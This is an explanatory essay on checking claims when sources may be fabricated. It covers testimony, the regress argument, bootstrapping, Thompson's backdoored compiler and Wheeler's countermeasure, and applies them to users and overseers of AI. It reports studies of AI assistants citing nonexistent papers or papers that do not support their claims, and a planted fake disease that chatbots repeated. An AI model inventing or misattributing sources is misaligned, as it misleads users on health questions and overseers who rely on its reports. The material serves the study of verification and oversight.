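# Checking Claims for Yourself When the Sources May Be Fabricated: Users, Investigators and Overseers of AI

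## What checking a claim for yourself involves

Self-verification means trying to find out whether a claim is true by investigating it yourself instead of accepting someone else's verdict. In practice it mostly means consulting more sources, such as a cited reference, a second article or someone who ought to know. Philosophers have long asked how much such checking can achieve. The question now also comes up in everyday life, because AI systems answer questions with lists of references, some of which are wrong or invented.

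Suppose a person who takes one medicine is prescribed a second and asks an AI assistant whether it is safe to take them together. The assistant says it is and cites three papers. The person has no medical training. Questions like this are common enough that researchers have tested chatbots on them. PSNet's *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (2024) summarises a study that asked Microsoft's Copilot about 50 widely used medicines and found its answers 88.7% accurate on average, though that chatbot is now old.

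In the second, larger case, an overseer at a company must approve or reject an AI-written research report with 40 citations. That number is normal for "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links per query and Google's averaged 113.

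### Testimony

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" to mean one person telling another something, whether or not it happens in a courtroom. Someone who sees a chair across the room believes it is there through perception, while someone who hears from a friend that there is a chair next door, and accepts it, believes this through testimony.

Some definitions of testimony are narrower. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, requires that the speaker be competent to state the truth on the matter and that the statement be evidence for it. A fraudulent paper would probably fail that test, and an AI system's output might too. Jennifer Lackey's later account is more useful here because part of it depends on the hearer. Under that part, an act of communication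 counts if the hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended. Documents, web pages and AI answers fit this definition more easily. In the broad sense, testimony is anything a person believes because they were told it or read it.

Much ordinary knowledge comes from other people's reports. No one remembers their own birth, so people learn their date of birth from their parents or from a certificate, on which a clerk recorded what someone else reported. A Norwegian who has never left Europe knows that Lima exists from maps, news and other people's accounts of their travels. Even a visitor to Lima would still rely on others for the city's name, which they would learn from the signs at the airport. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes David Hume's view that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than the kind that relies on other people's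 reports.

An opposing ideal is expressed in the motto the Royal Society took in 1660, *nullius in verba*, "take no one's word for it". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* cites the motto and suggests that the question of when to take people's word is arguably the fundamental one in its field.

It also matters whose word you are taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who have each learned that a plant is poison oak, one from a neighbour who knows a little about plants and the other from a botanist who studies that species. Both may know it, but the belief that came from the botanist seems better founded. The three papers support the answer about the medicines largely in this way. They make the claim appear to come from people who gave the medicines to patients and measured what happened, when otherwise the person would have only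 the assistant's word for it.

### Inspecting a thing and accepting a report of it

People can check some claims without relying on anyone's word. A reader who follows every line of a short proof does not need to know who wrote it, and a person who wonders how warm a room is can look at the thermometer. Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that it is appropriate to ignore who makes a claim when people can inspect it directly, but that when they cannot, the speaker's identity and what the speaker stands to lose by making the claim are real evidence.

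Checking a claim for yourself still involves some trust in others. Someone reading a thermometer trusts that the manufacturer calibrated it. Someone could also have tampered with it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fake objects can mislead the senses much as liars mislead listeners. But a person standing in front of a thermometer can test it by breathing on it or bringing a second one, which isn't possible with only a written record of last year's temperatures.

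Opening a cited paper is a good way to check what the assistant reported about it, but does almost nothing to verify what the researchers reported about their study. Suppose the person with the two medicines opens the first paper and reads that 60 volunteers took both for two weeks without a serious reaction. The person can see that the paper exists and contains these sentences. A patient reader could also check some of the arithmetic, or notice that the conclusion goes further than the results. But the reader can't observe the volunteers, the doses or the blood tests, and has only the researchers' word for them.

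Citations are still useful. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, a 2026 analysis of invented references, says they are meant to support the claim, give a route back to the original data and methods, and credit earlier work. The route back is the part that matters to someone checking a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chain of testimony has to end in a speaker who knows the thing directly, for instance by having seen it. A citation lets the reader move one or two links closer to that speaker. Going further usually means consulting another source, which is also testimony, and the regress argument starts from that fact.

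### Four ways a check can fail

When the person tries to confirm the assistant's answer through one of its three papers, four different things can go wrong:

1. The person cannot reach the source.
2. The source does not exist.
3. The source exists but does not support the claim.
4. The source supports the claim but is itself false.

A *fabricated source* is one that either does not exist or has content that somebody made up to look like a genuine report. An *unsupported citation* is a reference to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it.

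**Sources out of reach.** A lay reader can easily see that a link is dead, but it is much harder to tell why. The page may have moved, a publisher may have put it behind a paywall, or it may never have existed. Rao and colleagues separated these cases by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and treating a link with no archived copy as probably invented. Across ten models and agents, 5 to 18% of links were dead and 3 to 13% had no archived copy. For OpenAI's agent, roughly two thirds of the dead links had once led to real pages. The archive has gaps, so this method can mistake a real page for an invented one. A lay reader who knows about the archive can check links the same way, one at a time. For the medicine question, paywalls are harder to get around, because a reader who can see only an abstract may learn that a study took place but nothing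 about the doses.

**Sources that do not exist.** *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, defines a hallucinated citation as one that looks plausible but matches no valid scholarly record in its essential details, such as title, authors, venue and year. Reading the reference closely does not help much, because each part is believable on its own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated citations that list real surnames from the right field in combinations that never wrote a paper together, pair a respected journal with a title missing from its index, or nearly paraphrase a real title.

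Searching helps, and a lay reader is probably better placed to catch this failure than the other three. The person can paste each title into PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature, in a couple of minutes. But a failed search is weaker evidence than it seems. *CiteAnchor* (2026) took 388 paper citations that *CiteAudit* had labelled fake and traced 225 of them to a unique real publication. The label also covers serious errors in references to real works. A person who finds nothing under the exact title should therefore search for the authors and a few distinctive words before concluding that the assistant made the paper up.

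Entirely invented references have also become less common, at least in medicine. BMJ Group's release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that none of five chatbots gave a fully accurate reference list when tested in early 2025 with deliberately difficult health questions. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) later tested AI agents with biomedical search tools, and only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real record. Jeong contrasts this with a study of mathematical writing that found almost 54% of references fabricated, so the low figure can't be assumed to hold in other fields.

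**Sources that do not support the claim.** The same agents did worse at choosing real papers that supported their claims. Jeong estimates that 15.9% of the citations that led to a paper did not support the claim. In one case, an agent stated roughly correctly that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but attached the identifier of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The estimate comes from an AI judge, and a second judge from a different model family put it at 10.6%. If those rates held for the medicine question and errors were independent, there would be a 29 to 41% chance that at least one of the three papers did not support the answer. Jeong's questions were unsolved research problems, so agents may well do better on a routine question about two common medicines.

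Stricter tests find higher error rates. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports, then compared each claim with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. An AI judge did the scoring here too, and it counted a claim as unsupported if the page was unclear on the point. This partly explains why the error rate is higher than Jeong's, which covers citations to the wrong paper altogether.

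The person asking about the two medicines can easily spot a citation to an eye study, because anyone who opens it will see the problem. Subtler errors are harder to detect. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes citations in which the claim does appear in the source but has lost an important qualifier or changed direction in the answer. For example, the paper might have tested the two medicines only in healthy adults under 40, while the person asking is 75 and has weak kidneys. The limit may be printed plainly in the methods section, but a reader who does not know that kidney function affects how the body clears many medicines could read that line and move on.

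**Sources that are false.** A lay reader has almost no way to tell that a source is false. Suppose the two medicines were celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and pregabalin, an anticonvulsant that doctors also use against pain. In 2006 the anaesthetist Scott Reuben and colleagues published a study in *Anesthesia and Analgesia* that found the combination effective in patients having spinal surgery. The paper was real and concerned exactly these two medicines, so an assistant that cited it for the benefits of combining them would have described it correctly. Scientific American reported that an editorial in the same journal a year later praised Reuben's studies as "meticulously documented". *Prominent celecoxib researcher admits fabricating data in 21 articles* (Lenzer, 2009) describes how Reuben later admitted making up data in 21 of 72 indexed articles. Anesthesiology News reported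 the withdrawal of the 2006 paper and quoted a physician who said that without its data there was no real evidence that the combination worked. A careful reader today might find the withdrawal, but in 2007 there was none to find, and specialists were relying on the paper too.

Making a false source can also take little effort. In early 2024 a team that included the researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented a skin condition, bixonimania, and planted two blog posts and two research reports about it online. The reports went on a preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the lead author's name translates to "lying loser", which was a clue for readers who knew the language, but a more serious forger would have left it out. Several popular chatbots would still have offered the condition as an explanation for sore, itchy eyes, according to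 Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Someone who opened the reports while they were online would have found that they existed and that they supported the chatbot's answer.

### The overseer's position

In AI research, an *overseer* is the person, sometimes helped by AI, who must decide whether an AI system's work is acceptable. *Scalable oversight* means methods intended to let a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable AI system, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions of scalable oversight, a 2016 one about making good use of limited human attention and a 2022 one about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.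 *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses that the weaker party should supervise the stronger one reliably. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), ordinary supervision falls short because an AI agent can work faster than a person can review and can work outside the reviewer's expertise. Handing the review to another AI system does not remove the difficulty, because nobody has verified that the reviewing system is trustworthy, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes.

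The overseer with the 40 citations may be a good scientist with a salary and a deadline, unlike the person with the two medicines, but both have to judge work they could not have produced. The lay reader lacks the training, and the overseer may lack the training or just the time. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers well before it becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, a category in which the human supervises, corrects and approves. They point out that this definition does not require the human to understand what they approve. Checking 40 citations at ten minutes each takes almost seven hours. On Jeong's rates, the overseer should expect four to six of them to be attached to the wrong paper, and on the rates that Onweller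 and colleagues measured, nine or more would not support the claim.

The lay reader and the overseer are also alike in that somebody else chose their evidence. The lay reader sees the three papers the assistant selected, and the overseer sees the 40 the AI system selected. Seo and colleagues note that one model may answer a medical question from a government health agency and another from a personal wellness blog, and that the two answers can look identical. In their sample of 761,495 citations, 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject. Citation quality varied mostly with the company providing the system rather than with the model, which suggests that much of the selection happens in the search system, where neither reader can observe it. None of the four failures covers a paper that the system left out. Even if all 40 citations were reachable, real, relevant and true, the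 report could still be wrong because the system omitted a study that contradicts it.

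## The regress: why checking one source means trusting another

Suppose the person with the two medicines wants to know whether the first of the assistant's three papers is sound. PubMed lists it, but that helps only if PubMed keeps accurate records. A librarian vouches for PubMed, and now the person is relying on the librarian. The *regress argument* starts from this experience and concludes that such checking achieves nothing:

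1. A source supports a belief only if one has reason to think the source reliable.
2. That reason must not rest on the source itself.
3. Every other reason comes through sources that could equally be fabricated.
4. One cannot go on checking for ever.

Therefore one's investigation gives no support to what one believes.

The conclusion is much stronger than the claim that checking never makes anyone certain. It implies that a person who spent a week in a medical library would be no better placed than one who accepted the assistant's answer at once. Hardly anyone believes that, so at least one premise is probably false, or true only in a sense too weak to support the conclusion.

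Premise 2 needs a small repair because, as worded, it stops a paper from supporting itself but lets two papers support each other. The argument works only if the reason for trusting a source never depends on that source, even indirectly. Premises 1 and 3 also face well-known objections. Many philosophers reject premise 1 because they hold that people may accept what others tell them until they have a reason for doubt. Premise 3 is contradicted by a reader who redoes a paper's arithmetic, since that gives the reader a reason that doesn't come from another source.

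### The trilemma and the problem of the criterion

The regress argument goes back to the Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics who recommended suspending judgement. Anyone who asks for a reason, and then for a reason for that reason, will find that the chain never ends, returns to a claim already used, or stops at a claim nobody has defended. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after a Pyrrhonist who probably lived in the late first century CE. Premise 4 rules out the endless chain, and premise 2 rules out the circle. Premise 1 rules out stopping at an undefended claim, because under that premise a source supports nothing until one has a reason to trust it.

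The Pyrrhonists also raised the *problem of the criterion*, which concerns ways of finding things out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* states it this way: we can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable, but we can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gave us are true. If we use a second source to check those beliefs, we must first know that some of the second source's beliefs are true as well. With a finite number of sources, we eventually come back to one we have already used.

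The problem comes up whenever someone tests an AI system. The researchers who found Copilot's answers about medicines 88.7% accurate must have compared them with reference answers they took to be correct. Anyone who doubts those reference answers has to doubt the 88.7% as well.

### Whether a source can vouch for itself

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since an honest man and a liar would give the same reply. Premise 2 applies this reasoning to every source. But we seem to have nothing else to check our most basic sources against, such as sight and memory.

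Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gives the example of someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person can check by looking or by installing a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photographs. Suppose a researcher checked a large sample of such beliefs in this way, found 97% of them true, and inferred that sense perception is reliable. The argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises, but the researcher could accept those premises only by trusting sense perception. Using a source or method to establish its own reliability is called *epistemic circularity*.

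Alston holds that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeming to see a tree is enough to justify believing there is one, so long as nothing suggests otherwise. Then nobody has to prove that eyesight is reliable before using it, and the sample of true beliefs can count as evidence that it is. Some philosophers reply that one also needs a justified belief that such experiences are reliable. Alston answers that the same demand then applies to the experience and the belief together, and so on without end, so if we may stop somewhere, we may as well stop at the experience alone.

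This defence requires giving up premise 1. Someone who keeps premise 1 needs a reason to trust their eyes before believing them, and cannot get that reason from their eyes. Alston accepts that the argument could not rationally persuade a person who really doubted sense perception. In a 1993 book that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he adds that a crystal-ball gazer could argue in much the same way that if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is.

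In 2000, Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with allowing such arguments using a driver called Roxanne. Her car's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence either way. Titelbaum sets out Roxanne's reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. She sees that the gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the reading matches the tank on this occasion. She repeats this on many days, collects a perfect record of matches, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

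Philosophers call this procedure *bootstrapping*. If a reliable but untested gauge can justify beliefs about the tank, every step looks harmless, yet Roxanne has obviously not tested the gauge. The problem arises even without generalising from many days of readings. Titelbaum points out that if Roxanne already knew the gauge was either reliable or always wrong, a single reading would "prove" it reliable.

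Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know the source is reliable. Such theories make knowledge about reliability too easy to get. Requiring knowledge of reliability first would avoid this, but it brings back the problem of the criterion. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) also raises the opposing question of why we shouldn't use a method to certify its own legitimacy if it really is legitimate.

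### Inquiries that cannot fail

Titelbaum's diagnosis of Roxanne's mistake is the most useful one for anyone checking sources. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts without justification for a claim, knows in advance that the investigation will not justify the opposite claim, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow such investigations, because an inquiry that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it.

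In his illustration, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man, as rumour has it, and orders him to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is not. The penalty for disobedience is death, so the king will hear convincing stories either way and learn nothing about the rumour, even if every story is true.

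A person who asks the assistant whether its three papers are real is in the king's position if the assistant would answer "yes" regardless. If the assistant sometimes withdraws an invented reference when challenged, asking has some value because the answer could have been "no". So premise 2 is a little too strong, since a source can give evidence about itself when its own output could have exposed it as unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar point of Alvin Goldman's, that randomly unreliable eyesight would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs and so reveal that it was unreliable. A fuel gauge that jumps from empty to full in a parked car also reveals its fault. Consistent errors are not exposed this way, whether they come from a gauge that always reads a quarter too high or from a careful liar.

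Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick proposed a related test: a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Roxanne fails this test because she would have called the gauge reliable even if it were broken. But Vogel described cases in which ordinary knowledge by generalisation fails it too. Titelbaum instead asks what the investigator knows beforehand, an approach that does not require a theory of what would have happened in other circumstances.

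Alston's more generous view is little help to someone checking an AI system's citations, because it covers people who have no reason to doubt the source. Someone who has learned that assistants cite real papers for claims those papers do not support has a *defeater*, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that circular reasoning cannot remove such a doubt, because it relies on the beliefs the doubt has undermined. The overseer who knows the error rates for cited reports therefore cannot restore confidence in the 40 citations by asking the same AI system to confirm them, unless there is separate evidence that the system catches its own errors.

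### Where checking can stop

Nobody can complete an endless series of checks, so premise 4 looks safe. Most replies accept it and deny that stopping is fatal.

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs. Reid counted among these the belief that our faculties are reliable, which he took to be self-evident to common sense. The best objection is that common sense is itself a faculty. If we can learn from common sense that common sense is reliable, it is hard to see why a guru's followers could not learn from the guru that the guru is reliable. More modest foundations, such as the belief that certain words are on the screen, avoid this objection. But the person with the medicines wants to know what happened to 60 volunteers, and can't infer that from the words on the screen without further assumptions about who wrote them and why.

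Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a system rather than in a chain, and that the system includes beliefs about which sources are reliable. James Van Cleve objects that Roxanne still goes through the same steps, and the only difference is that she gains her knowledge all at once at the end instead of building it up from the premises. A more practical objection is that a forger can create sources that cohere. The team that invented the disease bixonimania planted both blog posts and research reports about it, so a reader could have found several documents that seemed to back each other up.

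Infinitists come closest to rejecting premise 4. They accept that nobody can work through infinitely many reasons, but say that nobody has to, as long as a further reason is available each time someone asks for one. The usual objection is that people can construct endless chains of reasons for false claims too, so an endless chain does not show that a claim is true. Infinitism also fits the checking of sources badly, because sources run out. Only a limited number of trials compare any two medicines, and a diligent reader may quickly reach the last of them.

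A fourth reply, from Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*, is that every inquiry leaves some things out of doubt. He wrote, "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." A historian comparing two letters, for example, does not first establish that the world existed last year. Crispin Wright develops this into an *entitlement*, a right to take certain things for granted without evidence, since refusing to do so would end in "cognitive paralysis". Duncan Pritchard objects that this shows only that relying on such assumptions is practical, which a sceptic can accept, and gives no reason to think them true.

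Even if Wright is right, hinges cover little of what a person checking sources needs. In his 1993 book, Alston defended relying on practices so rooted in our lives that we could give them up only with extreme difficulty, if at all. Sense perception and memory qualify, and perhaps so does believing other people in general. Relying on a particular AI assistant does not, because its user can close it and call a pharmacist. People can doubt the assistant while keeping nearly all their other beliefs, which makes the doubt worth investigating.

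### Deception everywhere and deception through one channel

The phrase "could equally be fabricated" in premise 3 covers two different worries. The *global* hypothesis is that all experience is deceptive, as in a lifelong dream. The *local* hypothesis is that one party controls everything that reaches a person through a particular channel, such as an AI assistant, a news site or a single laboratory.

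No observation can count for or against the global hypothesis of a perfect deception, because the deception would include that observation too. The hypothesis also doesn't help anyone decide which source to trust, since it applies equally to the assistant, the printed journal and the pharmacist. The person with the two medicines can therefore set it aside without refuting it.

The local hypothesis is the practical worry, and people can find evidence for and against it by checking sources outside the channel. In Titelbaum's story, some Italian nobles at court know the truth about the jester, so the king could have learned more by asking one of them than by listening all evening. If the assistant displays a paper in its own window but the journal's website has no such article, that is evidence that something is wrong with the channel. Finding the same article in a bound volume that a library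 has held for ten years would be good evidence against tampering by the assistant, because whoever controls the assistant would also have had to alter the library's copy.

A checker has to know which source a claim depends on. A bound volume of the journal would have confirmed that Scott Reuben's 2006 paper on celecoxib and pregabalin existed, but not that he had the data. For that, readers depended on Reuben himself, and a reader who compared several of his 21 fabricated articles would still have been relying on one man.

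A determined sceptic can protect the local hypothesis by widening it. Perhaps the same party planted the library's copy, and perhaps the pharmacist is part of the deception too. Each step is possible, but it requires the deceiver to have controlled more people and objects, often before knowing which of them anyone would consult. If the sceptic keeps going, the hypothesis becomes the global one and can no longer be tested. So premise 3 is true if "could" means that fabrication is merely possible, but then it gives no reason to distrust one source more than another. If "could" means that the suspected party had a realistic chance of fabricating the other sources too, premise 3 is often false and has to be judged case by case.

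### Thompson's compiler

Computer security has a well-studied case of local deception. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into an *executable*, which the machine runs. Someone who wants to know whether a program is safe will often read its source code and trust the compiler to translate it faithfully. But a compiler is a program too, and programmers often build each new version by compiling its source code with the old one.

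In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed in three stages how to exploit this. He began with a program that produces a copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and copy that too.

The second stage shows how a compiler can keep something that its source code no longer contains. Suppose programmers want a compiler for the language C to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose numeric code is 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the number with the symbol, because the installed compiler translates that symbol into 11. The source no longer contains the number, but every later version of the compiler gets it from the executable used to compile that version.

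In the third stage, Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change. When the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once and installing the executable, he could delete both changes from the source, and the clean source would still produce a tampered compiler.

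An auditor could now read every line of the source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Recompiling from the clean source would not help, because the auditor would be using the tampered compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, adds that Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler, the tool an auditor would use to read the executable directly.

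Even a standard test for compiler errors involves the same mistake Roxanne made. Programmers compile the compiler's source, use the result to compile the same source again, and check that two successive versions are identical. This catches many accidental errors, but Wheeler notes that a tampered compiler can pass, because it puts the same tampering into each new version.

Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to Wheeler, nobody ever detected it. But a set of online notes titled *Trusting Trust* reports that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the hidden code. If the notes are right, anyone who measured the file could have found evidence of the deception, though nobody could have found it by reading the source.

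### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler's reply, *diverse double-compiling*, develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. It brings in a second compiler from somewhere else. Call the suspect executable A, its published source code *s*, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have come from compiling *s* with an earlier copy of itself, the tester does the following:

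1. Compile *s* with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. A tampered compiler can pass this step, which only shows that the tester has control of the other things that affect the output.
2. Compile *s* with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile *s* with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B will almost certainly differ as files, because different compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. They should still behave alike, since both are supposed to be translations of *s*. Wheeler compares this with a short program that calculates 2+2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. In the test, the program is itself a compiler, so its output is another executable. If A is clean, A and B must give the same output when they compile *s*. A produces a copy of itself, as step 1 showed, and B produces C, so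 C and A are identical. If somebody tampered with A but not with T, B is a faithful translation of the clean source, so C is a clean compiler and does not match A.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that, given certain assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to its source code. He also tried double-compiling on four compilers, and it exposed a small compiler for the language Lisp that had been deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler produced the same output as the uncorrupted version for a program that calculates factorials, but different output for a login program. After he corrected the build process for GCC, a large and widely used compiler, the result matched the original exactly.

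A mismatch shows that at least one assumption failed, but the cause may be an ordinary defect in either compiler rather than sabotage. Even a match shows only that the executable does what the source code specifies, so somebody still has to read the source for malicious instructions.

The method also requires that T contain nothing that affects this particular job, though T can be slow and can even tamper with other jobs. If an attacker has put the same hidden code into T as is in A, T recognises *s* and inserts the tampering into B, B inserts it into C, and C matches A.

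| Suspect compiler A | Second compiler T | Comparison of C with A |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Match |
| Tampered | Clean | Mismatch |
| Tampered | Tampered, with a different effect on *s* | Mismatch |
| Tampered | Tampered, with the same effect on *s* | Match, and the tampering goes unnoticed |

An attacker who controls the test can do something even easier, which is to let it finish and then swap C for a copy of A. If the attacker doesn't control the test, Wheeler argues, the defender has the advantage, because the attacker must tamper in the same way with every compiler the defender might use, usually before the defender has chosen one. The defender can repeat the test with several compilers, or write a simple one and keep it secret.

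Double-compiling therefore gets around premise 2, because T does not depend on A. Premise 3 could still hold, since someone could have subverted T as well, but the attacker would have had to control far more. Wheeler describes a pass as "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one".

People who check documents have a harder time finding an equivalent of the second compiler. Software testers can require two files to be identical, but two honest trials of the same medicines will report somewhat different numbers, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence, because two honest research teams can easily make the same mistake, while nobody writes the same self-copying sabotage into two compilers by accident. And a source that looks independent may rely on the one being checked. In 2007, a patient who doubted Reuben's paper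 could have asked a pain specialist, who might well have relied on that paper to answer.

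## When it is reasonable to take someone's word

A patient who asks a pain specialist about a paper usually believes the specialist's answer. According to premise 1 of the regress argument, that answer supports nothing until the patient has some reason to think the specialist reliable. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the eighteenth century. David Hume thought our trust in other people's reports has to rest on experience, while Thomas Reid thought we may trust them without that support.

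### Reductionism and default trust

*Reductionists*, who follow Hume, think that trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, a woman hears a friend say he has a new puppy, remembers that people have mostly told her the truth, and infers that he has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Reductionists therefore accept premise 1 but avoid the regress by rejecting premise 3, because they think people have plenty of reasons that don't come from other people's reports.

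C. A. J. Coady doubted that anyone has checked enough reports first-hand to show from experience that testimony is generally reliable. A person would have to check a large sample of reports about history, medicine and biology, and nobody has the time. Asking other people to confirm the reports would mean relying on more testimony, which would also need checking.

Elizabeth Fricker replies that the hearer needs only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, not a view about testimony in general. That works well for the puppy, because the woman can go and look, and after a few visits she knows how far to believe her friend about pets. It works less well when a stranger gives a tourist directions to a hotel, because the tourist seems justified in believing the stranger but knows almost nothing about them. Small children are another difficulty, since a three-year-old has had no chance to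 test its parents, and Fricker exempts children from the requirement.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that children may have more evidence than this objection assumes. When a small child hears about the cat, or the toy under the piano, the child can see both the object and where the speaker is looking. The child could reasonably conclude that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press the point, and it would not justify much trust in distant experts, since people being right about a cat in the same room is only weak evidence that researchers are right about blood tests in another country.

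*Default trust* is the view that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Reid based it on human nature, because he thought people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept anything intelligible that is presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to, and that this entitlement does not depend on experience. If either is right, premise 1 is false and the regress never starts.

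Critics reply that default trust permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and to describe tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but doesn't know whether aliens keep diaries, write fiction or use these words as we do, so believing it seems irrational. An anonymous blog on an unfamiliar website is a more ordinary example. Some defenders of default trust add that hearers must watch for signs that a report is unreliable. This helps only if people can recognise the signs, and psychologists have found evidence that people are not very good at telling when a report is false.

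In Lackey's own view, whether a belief is justified depends on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs only enough reason to make trusting the speaker not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. Two patients could be equally sensible in trusting their specialists, even if one specialist has sound information and the other relied on Scott Reuben's invented data. On this view, only the first patient has a justified belief, and neither patient can tell whether their own belief is justified.

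Lackey's cases make a weak version of premise 1 plausible, namely that a hearer needs some reason to believe the speaker. But the tourist has such a reason, because people who live in a town usually know where its hotels are and rarely gain by lying about them. The regress argument needs a much stronger version, in which the hearer must first establish that the source is reliable, and the examples do not support that.

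Trust in experts seems harder to justify, because the hearer usually can't follow the expert's reasons. John Hardwig concluded in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, although he thought it could still give the layperson knowledge. Goldman objects that a person who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim can still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. For example, a listener has more reason to believe a sophisticated mathematical result when she recognises the passer-by announcing it as a mathematics professor than when she sees that the passer-by is a nine-year-old.

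### When known fakes become a reason for doubt

Reductionists and defenders of default trust agree that a defeater can remove the justification for believing a report. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver sits in a parked car with eyes closed and hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. The driver then looks and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Unlike that discovery, which concerns one speaker, a statistic about fabricated sources concerns a whole class of reports, most of which may be good.

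Shopkeepers face the same question with banknotes. They know that forged notes exist, but they can still reasonably accept a note without examining it. That changes if the police warn that a third of the fifties passed in their street this week were forged. The relevant figure is the share of fakes among things of the same kind that reach the person by the same route. If that share is high, it is a defeater (a reason not to take the report on trust) unless the person has something that sets this report apart from the rest of the group.

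Fabrication rates for AI citations vary enough to affect whether it is reasonable to presume that a cited paper exists. A user of the biomedical agents that Jeong tested can presume this, but the presumption is not reasonable for the mathematical writing that Jeong used as a contrast. Even with the biomedical agents, the user has better grounds for believing that the paper exists than that it supports the claim.

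Trusting each item by default can also mislead an overseer about a whole report. If 16% of citations fail to support their claims, as Jeong estimated, and the failures are independent, each of the 40 citations has an 84% chance of supporting its claim, but the chance that all 40 do is about one in a thousand. Even with the lower failure rate estimated by Jeong's second AI judge, it is about one in ninety.

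Some philosophers think that even rare fakes can undermine knowledge. *Real Fakes* points out that besides spreading false beliefs and suppressing true ones, fakes can undermine *warrant*, which is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. In a well-known thought experiment, a driver with good eyesight passes through a district full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows this, because the driver could so easily have been wrong. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies this to *deepfakes*, which are recordings fabricated by machine learning. Even if nearly everything a viewer believes from online videos is true, none of those beliefs would be safe from error in the way knowledge requires if the viewer could easily have come across one sophisticated fake. The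 argument extends to spoken testimony, since fraudsters already imitate voices.

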